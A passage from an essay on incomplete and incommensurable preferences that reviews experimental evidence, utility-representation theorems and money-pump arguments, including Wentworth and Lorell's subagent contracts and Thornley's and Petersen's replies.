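Several checks suggest that participants did not confuse "don't know" with "the same". When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Participants also answered "don't know" more often when the gambles were far apart, so that choosing between them meant giving up a lot in one outcome to gain a lot in the other. For comparisons with the $14 and $2 gamble, the average distance was 9.20 for "don't know" and 5.96 for "the same". A range of admissible exchange rates would produce a similar pattern, because a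 small difference in the rate changes the total more in a larger trade.

A weaker check is that someone who can't rank gamble *p* against gamble *r* should not prefer *r* to a gamble that pays more than *p* in every outcome. When participants had a strict preference in such a comparison, they preferred the improved gamble 87% of the time. The figure was 89% for pairs they had ranked the same, so this check barely distinguishes gaps from indifference. It also leaves out comparisons in which a person still had no strict preference after the improvement, which matter most for the small-improvement argument.

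Uncertainty about the odds explained little of the incompleteness. Of the participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact probability, 37% said it at least once. They concluded that most of the incompleteness came from imprecise tastes about how much risk to accept. This evidence is closer to the question about friendship and music than the urns are, although money is still the only good involved.

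### Reversals and noise

Nielsen and Rigotti also gave the same people the same comparisons without the "don't know" and "the same" answers. Participants who had expressed a strict preference now chose the other gamble 14% of the time. Counting any such reversal as a sign of incomplete preferences raises the share of people who have them from 39% to 98%.

The higher figure should not carry much weight. Suppose a person with complete preferences makes enough random slips to reverse 14% of their answers. Over 40 comparisons, the chance they never reverse is about one in 400, so almost everyone would appear to have a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish gaps from randomness in choice. Their better argument for hidden gaps is that people tended to reverse their choices in the same comparisons where others said "don't know" (the correlations were 0.83 and 0.80 for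 the two reference gambles). But a person who has a definite preference and cannot see it clearly would also have most trouble with close comparisons, so the correlation does not rule out Regan's view.

A similar difficulty affects a much older kind of evidence, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) applies the standard test for such mismatches to many earlier experiments, and the test rejects stable preferences in 56% of them. According to the paper, though, the test assumes that choices and prices contain the same random noise. People with stable preferences can therefore fail it if they make larger errors when naming prices than when choosing.

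Group data can also mislead by making firm preferences look like indecision. In a snack experiment in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), participants answered the same two questions ten times, and most gave the same answers every time. Nine of these consistent participants ranked fruit snacks above 3 Musketeers bars and those above M&M's, while six had the opposite order. Their pooled answers would look like those of one person who could not decide.

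In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested how closely one utility function can fit one person's choices. They examined 154 people who had repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different event. Only 20 people made choices that exactly maximised some utility function, and nobody exactly maximised expected utility with equal probabilities for the three events. If we allow for small mistakes by reducing each budget by no more than a tenth, the choices of at least 68% of participants are consistent with some utility function, and those of about 29% are also consistent with expected utility.

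These participants had to choose something each time, so neither result measures gaps. Someone with no exchange rate can look consistent by following a rule of thumb, such as splitting the money almost evenly, while carelessness can make someone look inconsistent even if they have an exact rate. The results do show that a single function can summarise many people's choices about money well, even where it is not exactly right.

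### Waiting, and leaving it to chance

A person who pays to put off a decision may have a gap in their preferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked participants to choose among headsets, and in one version participants could pay a little to postpone the choice until the end of the experiment. About 35% did so at least once. For most of those who postponed, transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation.

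The same experiment also provides evidence for the ignorance reading. Some participants who had to choose every time became more consistent as the session went on, although nobody gave them new information about the headsets. They may have been discovering a preference they already had or forming a new one, and their choices alone do not show which. Shard theory allows for both, since a person might slowly notice how strongly a headset appeals to them, or might strengthen the appeal by thinking about it.

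Randomising is just as hard to interpret. Arts, Ong and Qiu found a relationship between people's confidence in a decision and their willingness to randomise. It held when they manipulated confidence by varying how complex the gambles were and how much experience participants had with them. If experience changes whether someone randomises, at least some randomising probably reflects uncertainty about one's own tastes, which experience can reduce. Experience should have less effect if people randomise because the options are permanently incommensurable.

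In Adeney, *Motivating Mixtures*, participants could set their chance of receiving each of two gambles, or skip the question and accept a substitute they had not seen. They skipped about 10% to 15% of the questions. In about half of the rest, they gave one gamble a 100% chance, so they often had a clear preference even though they could choose a mixture. Unlike a simple offer to flip a coin, this method also distinguishes wanting a mixture from being unable to answer.

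Estimates of how common indecision is vary with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti's review covers early studies in which about 10% of participants showed indecision, and a later one in which 87% said at least once that they were unsure. Participants in the later study still had to name a point at which they would switch from one option to the other, so admitting doubt had no consequences for them. Many people evidently have no ready answer to some comparisons. None of these experiments shows that they would still have no answer however long they reflected, which is what Raz's reading requires.

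### Trades that people refuse to consider

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied a different kind of resistance. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on an operation to save a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants condemned him for choosing the other needs. They also judged him more harshly for saving the boy after long thought than for saving him at once. When he had to choose which of two boys would live, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

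The effect of taking time suggests that people object to weighing a life against money at all, whatever the result. Someone who refuses to name a price may then be following a norm about what one may be seen to do, and may still have an exchange rate that shows up elsewhere, such as in how much extra they will pay for a safer car. The participants also clearly thought that the boy's life should come before the money, so their answers are better evidence of trumping or of a very high price than of incomparability.

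Elizabeth Anderson offers a deeper defence of such refusals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose the only way to save one's dying mother is to give up a friendship. Anderson thinks a decent person considers what they owe to each and has no good reason to compare the overall value of mother and friend. She holds that where a comparison has no practical use, a claim that one is more valuable is neither true nor false. Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson regards as pointless. A hospital with a fixed budget has to choose what to spend it on, and its choices imply some rate between lives and other goods even if nobody there will state it.

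### A common currency in the brain

A more direct test seems to be whether the brain converts different goods into a common currency. In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined data from thirteen brain-imaging studies to find areas where activity rises with the value a person places on a reward, whatever the reward is. They found the main overlap in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain. They took this to support the economists' idea that people choose as if they had put every option on one scale.

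Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people compare options only with respect to some narrower value that the situation makes relevant, not on a universal scale. Suppose a university must choose between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. In their view, the first candidate's lead of 22 in h-index can't be weighed against the second's lead of 3 in teaching, because research and teaching have no common measure, so the selectors have to decide which of the two values to go by.

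Walasek and Brown admit that the absence of a universal scale is hard to prove, and mainly argue that inconsistent choices are less surprising without one. Random noise and shifting weights also make them less surprising. Their hiring example overstates their case too. A candidate with an h-index of 61 and a teaching score of 10 is surely better for the job than one with 62 and 4, although the selectors would give up some research for better teaching. Research and teaching seem partly incommensurable, like friendship and music. But Walasek and Brown are right that choices between gambles are unrepresentative of the choices people face, and most of the experiments on gaps use gambles.

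The brain-imaging evidence does not settle the dispute, because a signal that rises with value during a choice may only reflect how the person reached that choice. People who have to choose will pick something even between options they cannot rank. We should therefore expect a stronger signal for the chosen option whether the person had an exchange rate beforehand or made one up on the spot.

A common signal also doesn't show that the rate is stable. Suppose the signal tracked the total for each evening exactly, while the weights differed between the friend's house and the piano as before. It would predict both choices correctly. To find out whether a single rate lies behind them, researchers would have to measure how much the signal rises with an extra unit of friendship and with an extra unit of music, then repeat the measurement in another setting. In this example, the two measurements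 would give different rates.

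## When can a set of values be represented by one utility function?

Experiments have found gaps in some people's preferences, but they can't tell us which patterns of preference a single utility function is able to represent. That is a mathematical question, and the best-known answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked on it in the 1940s. They considered options that may be gambles, such as a 30% chance of a concert and otherwise an evening at home. A person's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they meet four conditions, which economists call axioms:

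- **Completeness:** of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that offers some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- **Continuity:** if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble with a high enough chance of X and otherwise Z is better than Y, and one with a low enough chance of X is worse than Y.

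A person can satisfy all of these conditions without having a common unit for friendship and music, because the theorem constructs a unit from gambles. A perfect evening, scored (10, 10) for friendship and music, gets the number 1, and an empty evening at home, scored (0, 0), gets 0. The concert, B = (3, 7), is then compared with a gamble that gives the perfect evening with some probability and the empty one otherwise. If the person likes the two equally when that probability is 50%, B gets 0.5. This method gives each evening a number even if the person could not have said how much they prefer one to another.

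This procedure fails if the person's preferences have a gap. Suppose they judge gambles by average scores, and every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. B scores 5.4 at one end of the range and 4.6 at the other, while the perfect evening scores 10 throughout. The person therefore prefers B to the gamble when the chance of a perfect evening is below 46%, and prefers the gamble when it is above 54%. In between they have no preference, which violates completeness, so no single chance matches B.

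Trumping leaves the ranking complete but can break continuity. Someone who puts friendship first, even when only a chance of it is at stake, prefers X = (8.5, 0) to Y = (8, 10) for the friendship, and Y to Z = (8, 0) for the music. Continuity requires this person to prefer Y to a gamble that gives a low enough chance of X and otherwise gives Z. But a 1% chance of X raises the expected friendship from 8 to 8.005, and the person gives up all ten units of music for it. They would do the same for any chance above zero, even one in a million.

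Discontinuity, a weaker condition, can hold without breaking any axiom. If music counts for *m*/(1 + *m*), as in the earlier example, one unit of friendship outranks any amount of music, but enough music outranks a 1% chance of that unit.

Shifts of context raise a different problem. The person who gives friendship a weight of 0.6 at the friend's house and 0.4 at the piano satisfies all four axioms in each place, but the axioms are conditions on one set of preferences, and this person has two. Before looking for a utility function, someone has to decide whether it should represent the preferences the person has at the friend's house, at the piano, or when thinking it over later.

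### Why a gap is not a tie

It's tempting to repair completeness by treating "no preference" as a tie and giving both options the same number. The evening with the friend, A = (8, 2), and its improved version, A+ = (8.5, 2), show why this fails. Write *u* for the supposed function:

1. The person has no preference between A and B, so *u*(A) = *u*(B).
2. The person has no preference between A+ and B, so *u*(A+) = *u*(B).
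3. Therefore *u*(A+) = *u*(A), but the person prefers A+ to A, which requires *u*(A+) to be higher.

Giving A and B different numbers also fails, as it did for Raz's two careers. The proof doesn't use gambles or weights, so it applies to any agent with this pattern of preferences, including one whose values have no scores.

*Why Not Subagents?*, a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the term "strong incompleteness" for cases where an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They exchange one pizza for another only if both want to. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they won't exchange either of these for anchovy, or the reverse.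 John and David each have complete preferences, and their preferences are incomplete only when they have to act together. Two shards would produce the same pattern if each could veto a plan, although shard theory doesn't specify how bids combine that precisely.

Strong incompleteness is also the only obstacle when the number of options is finite and preferences are transitive. Wentworth and Lorell show this by sorting options into groups, so that the agent has no preference between members of the same group. Suppose the agent prefers *y* to *x* and has no preference between *x* and *z*. Without strong incompleteness, the agent must prefer one of *y* and *z* to the other. It can't prefer *z*, because it would then also prefer *z* to *x*, so it prefers *y*. For any two groups, the agent therefore prefers every option in one to every option in the other, and numbering the groups from least to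 most preferred gives a utility function.

Whether a person has a utility function can depend on which options we include. If A and B are the only evenings on offer, a function that assigns 1 to both doesn't contradict any preference, although it can't distinguish a preferential gap from a tie. If we add A+, no function can represent the person's preferences. Preferential gaps remain after small improvements by definition, so whenever goods come in small enough amounts, a list that includes the improved options will contain a case of strong incompleteness.

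### One function that keeps the preferences and adds others

An ordinary utility function gives *x* a higher number than *y* exactly when the person prefers *x* to *y*. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the economist Robert Aumann (1962) required only that *x* get a higher number if the person prefers it to *y*, and an equal number if the person is indifferent between them, so a higher number no longer implies a preference.

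In the running example, a weight of 0.55 on friendship gives such a function. A scores 5.3, A+ scores 5.575 and B scores 4.8. An option that scores higher than another at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 also does so at 0.55, so the function respects every preference the person has. It also ranks both A and A+ above B, which the person does not. A full ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills in the gaps is called a completion. The weights of 0.5 and 0.45 considered earlier give other completions.

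Not all incomplete preferences have such a function, because some form of continuity is still necessary. In a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It does hold if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or with a stronger continuity assumption. The example of the two evenings meets the first condition. Two linear functions define all its preferences, because an option that scores at least as high as another at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 also does so at every weight in between.

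### A set of functions that keeps the gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may be unable to decide between some options. They thought a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they considered it less satisfactory and did not develop it.

Sixty years later, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied a theory of this kind, which represents a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. The person likes gamble *p* at least as much as gamble *q* if and only if every function in the set gives *p* an expected utility at least as high as *q*'s. When the functions disagree about which gamble is better, the person does not rank the two gambles. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set of functions exists whenever preferences satisfy transitivity, independence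 and a slightly stronger form of continuity, as long as the possible prizes form a compact set. Evenings with two scores between 0 and 10 form a compact set.

In the running example, the functions with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 form the faithful set. They all rank A+ above A but disagree about B, so the representation correctly leaves B unranked against both. This is nearly the same as the rule from the start, which counted one option as better only if it scored higher at every admissible weight. The two rules differ only when two options tie at some weights in the range and one scores higher at the rest. Dubra and colleagues then count the higher-scoring option as better.

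A set of utility functions preserves comparisons that would be lost if each option were given a range of numbers instead. On the scale where a perfect evening scores 1, A would get 0.44 to 0.56, A+ would get 0.46 to 0.59 and B would get 0.46 to 0.54. The ranges for A and A+ overlap even more than those for A and B, so they don't show that A+ is better than A whichever weight we use. The set of functions does show this, because each function scores all the options at the same weight, and A+ scores higher than A in every one.

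The preferences also determine the set, apart from differences that have no effect on any ranking. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 alone represent the same person as the whole range between them, because a score at any weight in between is an average of the scores at the two ends. The person prefers the evening (7, 3.6) to A because it scores higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Extending the range to 0.65 would remove that preference, because at 0.65 the evening scores 5.81 and A scores 5.9.

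One utility function can represent a person faithfully only if the set of utility functions that represents their preferences can be reduced to that one. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) point out in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* that this is possible exactly when the preferences are complete.

Danan and colleagues' main theorem is about societies, but it also suggests why a range of weights is a natural model for a person with several shards. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society that has expected-utility preferences, as do all its members. He showed that if the society likes one gamble at least as much as another whenever every member does, then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, represents the society's preferences. Danan and colleagues allow preferences to be incomplete. If the members' preferences are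 complete but the society's are not, a set of weighted sums represents the society's preferences.

The running example has this form, with shards in place of members. Friendship and music each have a definite score, and only the weight each should get is left open. But the analogy requires each shard to rank gambles as if it had its own expected-utility function. This is a strong assumption, and Pope and Turner claim much less about shards.

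Manolo (2002), a pseudonymous draft of the paper by Dubra and colleagues, also uses the set of functions to show that a completion exists, by adding them together. If every function gives *x* at least as much as *y*, and at least one gives it more, then their sum gives *x* more. The set may be infinite, so the draft picks out a sequence of functions that represents the same preferences and shrinks each one so that the total stays finite. With only the two end weights, 0.4 and 0.6, adding a quarter of the function at 0.4 to three quarters of the function at 0.6 gives the function at 0.55.

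### When one value always comes first

Gaps in a person's preferences were the reason for using a set of utility functions. Someone who always puts friendship first has no such gaps, but a single function can still fail to represent their preferences, even without gambles.

Take a lexical ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. More friendship always wins, and music matters only when friendship is equal. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that if both goods vary continuously, no function with real numbers as values can represent this ranking. Mark Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short proof:

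1. Suppose there is such a function. For every level of friendship *a*, the evening (*a*, 2) is better than (*a*, 1), so there is an interval between their two numbers.
2. If *b* is a higher level of friendship, then (*b*, 1) is better than (*a*, 2). The interval for *b* therefore lies entirely above the interval for *a*, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction. Each level of friendship therefore has a fraction that belongs to no other level.
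4. But it is possible to put all fractions in a single list, first, second, third and so on, and impossible to do this with all the levels of a continuous good. There are not enough fractions, so the function cannot exist.

Sudden jumps in the ranking cause the problem. An evening of (8, 2) is worse than one of (8, 7), but adding even a tiny amount of friendship to the first makes it the better of the two. Debreu also proved that complete and transitive preferences over continuous goods have a utility function if small changes to the options never cause such jumps.

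The proof fails if friendship comes in steps. Suppose its score moves in half units and music runs from 0 to 10. The function "friendship plus music divided by 21" then gives the lexical ranking, because music adds at most 10/21, which is less than half a unit. This function can represent someone who puts friendship first when the outcomes are certain but won't give up much music for a small chance of more friendship. However, it can't represent the person who gave up ten units of music for a 1% chance of (8.5, 0), because it ranks the sure evening (8, 10), at about 8.48, above the gamble, at 8.005.

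Melvin Hausner found a representation for that person, also in 1954, by replacing the single number with a list of numbers, or vector. In the version for gambles described by Blume et al. in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, each gamble gets a vector of expected utilities, and the person prefers the gamble with the larger number in the first entry where the vectors differ. The sure evening becomes (8, 10) and the gamble becomes (8.005, 0), so the person prefers the gamble, whose first entry is larger. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that vectors compared in this way can represent a transitive ordering of alternatives of any kind.

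Hausner's vectors and the sets of functions in the previous section are both "many-dimensional", but only the vectors guarantee that the person can compare any two options. A later entry in a vector matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. With a set of functions, the person has a preference only when every function ranks the options the same way.

In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) calls an outcome "incommensurably preferable" to others if any chance of it, however small, outranks all of them. This sense of "incommensurable" differs from the earlier ones, because here every pair of options has a clear ranking. In his military example, a commander might risk nearly everything to win a war, and all supplies to save manpower. Herzberg also shows that a single number can replace the vector if infinite numbers are allowed. With an infinite number *I*, we could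 give the two evenings 8*I* + 2 and 3*I* + 7, and no finite amount of music would make up the difference. But this is not an ordinary utility function, because its values are not all real numbers.

A person might put friendship ahead of everything else and also have no settled rate of exchange between music and food. Herzberg represents such preferences with a utility vector. As with Aumann's function, a preferred option always ranks higher, but an option that ranks higher isn't always preferred. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that machines built to assist people also need to handle incomplete preferences and lexical priorities.

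### Representing values and adding to them

People who disagree about whether partly incommensurable values "have" a utility function may both be right. Aumann's theorem guarantees a function that contradicts none of the person's preferences, but the three-line proof shows that any such function also adds preferences the person doesn't have. This function, called a completion, looks exactly like an ordinary utility function, so it is easily mistaken for one that contains only the person's preferences. At a weight of 0.55, the ranking of A+ above A comes from the person's values and the ranking of A above B comes from the choice of 0.55, but the scores of 5.575, 5.3 and 4.8 don't show this. Manolo makes the general point that nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function.

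The additions are substantial. The person's values don't determine whether to give up between about 0.67 and 1.5 units of music for one unit of friendship. The completion settles all of these trades at a rate of about 1.22 units of music per unit of friendship. Whether an agent has reason to settle them and how to choose the rate are separate questions.

A completion can also exclude options that the person's values permit. Suppose a fourth evening, D = (5, 5), offers some chamber music at the friend's house. It scores 5 at every weight. B beats D at 0.4 and loses to it at 0.6, while A+ does the reverse, so D is unranked against both, and the person could reasonably choose it. But no single weight selects D, because B scores more than 5 at any weight below 0.5 and A+ does at any weight above about 0.46, so at least one of them always beats D.

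There is some reason to exclude D, as the completion does, if the person is willing to leave the evening to chance. A gamble with a 45% chance of A+ and otherwise B has a higher expected score than D at every admissible weight, so it is better than D by the person's values. If no such gamble is available, those values give no reason to reject D, and only the rankings added by the completion exclude it.

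How much the additions matter depends on what the function is for. The 0.55 function may accurately summarise the choices of someone who has chosen at its rate of 1.22 for years. They would have made the same choices if their values had fixed that rate all along. But on Raz's view, the function would be wrong as a measure of how good the evenings are, because it ranks A above B when neither is better.

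## Does an agent lose anything by leaving its values partly unranked?

A person whose preferences have gaps has no utility function, but they are not necessarily making a mistake. The best-known argument that the gaps are a mistake uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards even though they were willing to make each one.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic whose preferences run in a circle. The academic prefers being a full professor on $5,000 to being an associate professor on $5,500, and prefers the associate job to being an assistant professor on $6,000, but prefers the assistant job to the full professorship. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

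Preferences with gaps need not contain a cycle, so the money pump has to work differently. Suppose the person holds A+ = (8.5, 2), the slightly better evening with the friend, and every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. A trader offers the concert, B = (3, 7), in exchange. The person has no preference between the two evenings and agrees. The trader then offers A = (8, 2) for B, and the person, again having no preference, agrees. They now hold A, which scores lower than A+ at every admissible weight. They have lost half a unit of friendship and gained nothing in return.

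The loss can grow if the person considers each offer on its own. If they start with (8.5, 2), the trader could offer (3, 7), then (6.4, 2), then (3, 4.3) and then (4.6, 2). Each new evening is better than the last at some admissible weight and worse at another, so the person has no preference against any of the swaps. But the final evening has just over half the friendship of the first and the same amount of music.

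### What the argument assumes

The academic wanted each new contract, whereas the person with the gap merely had nothing against each swap. They could have kept A+, or stopped at B, without acting against any preference. To show that the gap itself is irrational, the argument needs several assumptions, which Gustafsson sets out with unusual care:

- The person knows in advance every trade that the trader will offer. Losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.
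- Their preferences stay the same throughout.
- They may choose any option unless they prefer another available option to it.
- Only the options that are still open matter to a choice. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- A is the same outcome whether or not the person could have had A+.

The last assumption rules out an easy defence of the person's choices. They might say that A after giving up A+ is a different evening from A alone, and that they have no complaint about ending up with it. Gustafsson replies that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, any series of choices would count as rational.

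Separability matters most when preferences have gaps. Someone who looks ahead can plan to swap A+ for B and then stop. But once A+ is gone, under separability they must ignore it, so A is just as permissible as B and their preferences don't require them to keep to the plan.

In Gustafsson's example, circular preferences make the loss unavoidable even for someone who looks ahead. Suppose the academic holds the full professorship. The dean will offer the same post for a small fee, then the associate post, then the assistant post, moving to the next offer only if the academic refuses. At the last offer, the academic would take the assistant post because they prefer it to the full professorship. Knowing this, they would take the associate post at the second offer, because they prefer it to the assistant post. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus a fee and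 the associate post, and the academic pays the fee, even though refusing all three offers would have kept the same job for free.

Such reasoning doesn't force the person with the gap into a loss, because at least one harmless choice remains open at each step. Gustafsson still defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, and to make the loss compulsory he adds a principle of precaution. Roughly, a person should avoid entering a situation in which they might choose something worse than they could have had, if entering it cannot make them better off. This principle is demanding because the person fully controls the later choice. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, points out that it matters beyond completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

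### The committee and its contract

John Wentworth's 2019 post *Why Subagents?* gives a different reason to think that gaps are harmless. It compares an agent with gaps to a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose one member gives friendship a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. If the committee holds A+, the first member vetoes the swap for B, and the money pump never starts. The committee accepts only swaps that both members prefer, so no series of swaps can leave either member worse off than at the start.

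Such a committee has no utility function over evenings. It keeps whichever of A+ or B it already has, so the outcome depends on where it started. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, in which every trader can refuse a deal. He argued that nobody can exploit an efficient market, even though the market as a whole does not maximise anything.

Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, persuaded him that this was wrong, and John Wentworth and David Lorell published the retraction in 2023. The veto protects the committee from losses but can make it miss a gain. Suppose the committee holds A. A trader will offer to swap A for B and, if the committee accepts, will then offer to swap B for A+. The member who favours friendship vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A, although both members would have preferred A+.

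Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a contract, which they explain with their shared pizza. With sausage and cheese added to the menu, each man's utilities are:

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They could agree to give up these two vetoes before any offers arrive. They would then have a complete joint ranking of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, from best to worst.

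Whether both of them gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 80 they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other 60 they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy three times as often as he gains it, so he has no reason to sign the contract. The contract therefore uses a random draw at signing to decide whether each of them gives up his veto. They choose the two probabilities so that the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same.

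To find these probabilities, they first set both to 1 and check whether anchovy becomes more or less common than before. Here it falls from 60 evenings to 20, so John gives up his veto for certain, and they lower David's probability until anchovy is back at 60. A suitable value exists because the expected number of anchovy pizzas changes continuously with David's probability, from 80 at a probability of 0 to 20 at 1. The right value is one third. If anchovy had become more common instead, David would have given up his veto for certain and they would have lowered John's probability.

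| Expected evenings and totals | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives his up, David with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

The randomised contract in effect turns 20 mushroom pizzas into 20 pepperoni ones, and both men gain. If the draw lets David keep his veto, anchovy and pepperoni are the only disputed toppings still unranked against each other, and a utility function can treat them as tied. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with strong incompleteness has a reason to change its own preferences until it has a utility function. They add that if real markets have incomplete preferences, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

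Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument for others to make rigorous, and they list several weaknesses. The two men must agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They may also need to revise the contract as they learn more. Their behaviour is odd, because they consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this combination makes sense if someone else, such as a designer, chooses the preferences in advance, or if evolution or a training process shapes them.

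The contract also gives no information about how anchovy really compares with pepperoni. If the frequencies of the two offers were swapped, David would always give up his veto and John would do so only a third of the time, although neither man's tastes had changed. Likewise, if two shards settled their differences this way, the exchange rate between friendship and music would depend partly on which evenings happened to be on offer.

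### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley replies that the pizza argument defeats only one way of choosing with gaps in one's preferences, a short-sighted rule under which any member can veto the next trade. He proposes that an agent never settle on an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a person who gave up A+ for B must refuse to trade B for A. Refusing goes against none of their preferences, because they never preferred A to B.

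A more general version of the rule also prevents missed gains. The agent considers every series of trades open to it and rules out any whose result is worse than another's. It may then choose freely among the rest. If the person holds A, and accepting B will lead to an offer of A+, the possible results are A, B and A+. The rule excludes A because A+ is better, so the person accepts B and can then either keep it or trade it for A+. They avoid the missed gain without a contract, and they still have no preference between A+ and B.

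One might worry that the rule about past refusals will sometimes force the agent to choose against its preferences. Thornley argues that it won't, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices:

1. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y.
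2. The rule could force a choice against the agent's preferences only if the agent also preferred Y to Z.
3. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to Z as well. Both results of turning down X would be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X in the first place.

Thornley's rule violates separability, since someone who has turned down A+ must treat the choice between B and A differently from someone who never had A+. Gustafsson objects in general to agents who stick to plans in this way. The objection is strong against people with circular preferences, because the academic could only escape the original pump by at some point refusing a contract they preferred. Someone with a gap never has to do that. Their values allow either B or A, so they use the memory of A+ only to decide between two options they were free to choose anyway. It is hard to see why rationality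 should require them to ignore that memory.

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know in advance which trades will be available. A pair who exchange mushroom for anchovy don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose someone who trades A for B has a 50% chance of being offered A+, which they intend to take. Accepting B is then an even gamble between A+ and B. The gamble scores higher than A at a weight of 0.4 (5.0 against 4.4) but lower at 0.6 (5.25 against 5.6). The person therefore has no preference between the gamble and A, and may reasonably keep A.

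An agent with gaps has good reason to reject the principle that one option is better than another if it is better in one possible outcome and no worse in the other. The principle implies that the person should accept the gamble, which leads either to A+, which is better than A, or to B, which is no worse than A. But it also implies that A and B are each better than the other. Let A− and B− be slightly worse versions of A and B, and A+ and B+ slightly better ones, with all the friendship evenings unranked against all the concerts. Consider a coin toss that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails. By the principle, B is better than the coin toss, because B is better than B− and no worse than A+. The coin toss is in turn better than A, because B− is no worse than A and A+ is better. So B is better than A. A coin toss between A− and B+ shows in the same way that A is better than B.

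If the agent doesn't know that an offer of A+ might follow, it may well miss the gain. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win. Missing the gain doesn't show that anything was wrong with the agent's preferences, and an agent that never learns what it missed won't change its preferences because of it. In the remaining case, where the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted, Thornley accepts that completing the agent's preferences can help, but the argument is then about what the designer should do.

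### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen formalised this defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it to accept a sure loss, opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and invulnerable if it is both.

When there is no uncertainty, even a short-sighted agent with gaps in its preferences cannot be forced into a loss, as long as those preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. To force a loss, a money pump would need the agent to strictly prefer every step, and those steps would form such a cycle. Petersen's condition is weaker than transitivity, and preferences have a completion exactly when they meet it. So an agent whose preferences have a completion cannot be forced into a loss, whether or not it ever adopts that completion.

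Opportunism requires more. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and follows one that wasn't worse than any of the others earlier on. He proves that an agent using this rule is invulnerable whether it makes a new plan at every step or reasons backwards from its final choices. The proofs cover uncertain outcomes and any number of choices. He has to assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards, but only for agents that make a new plan at every step.

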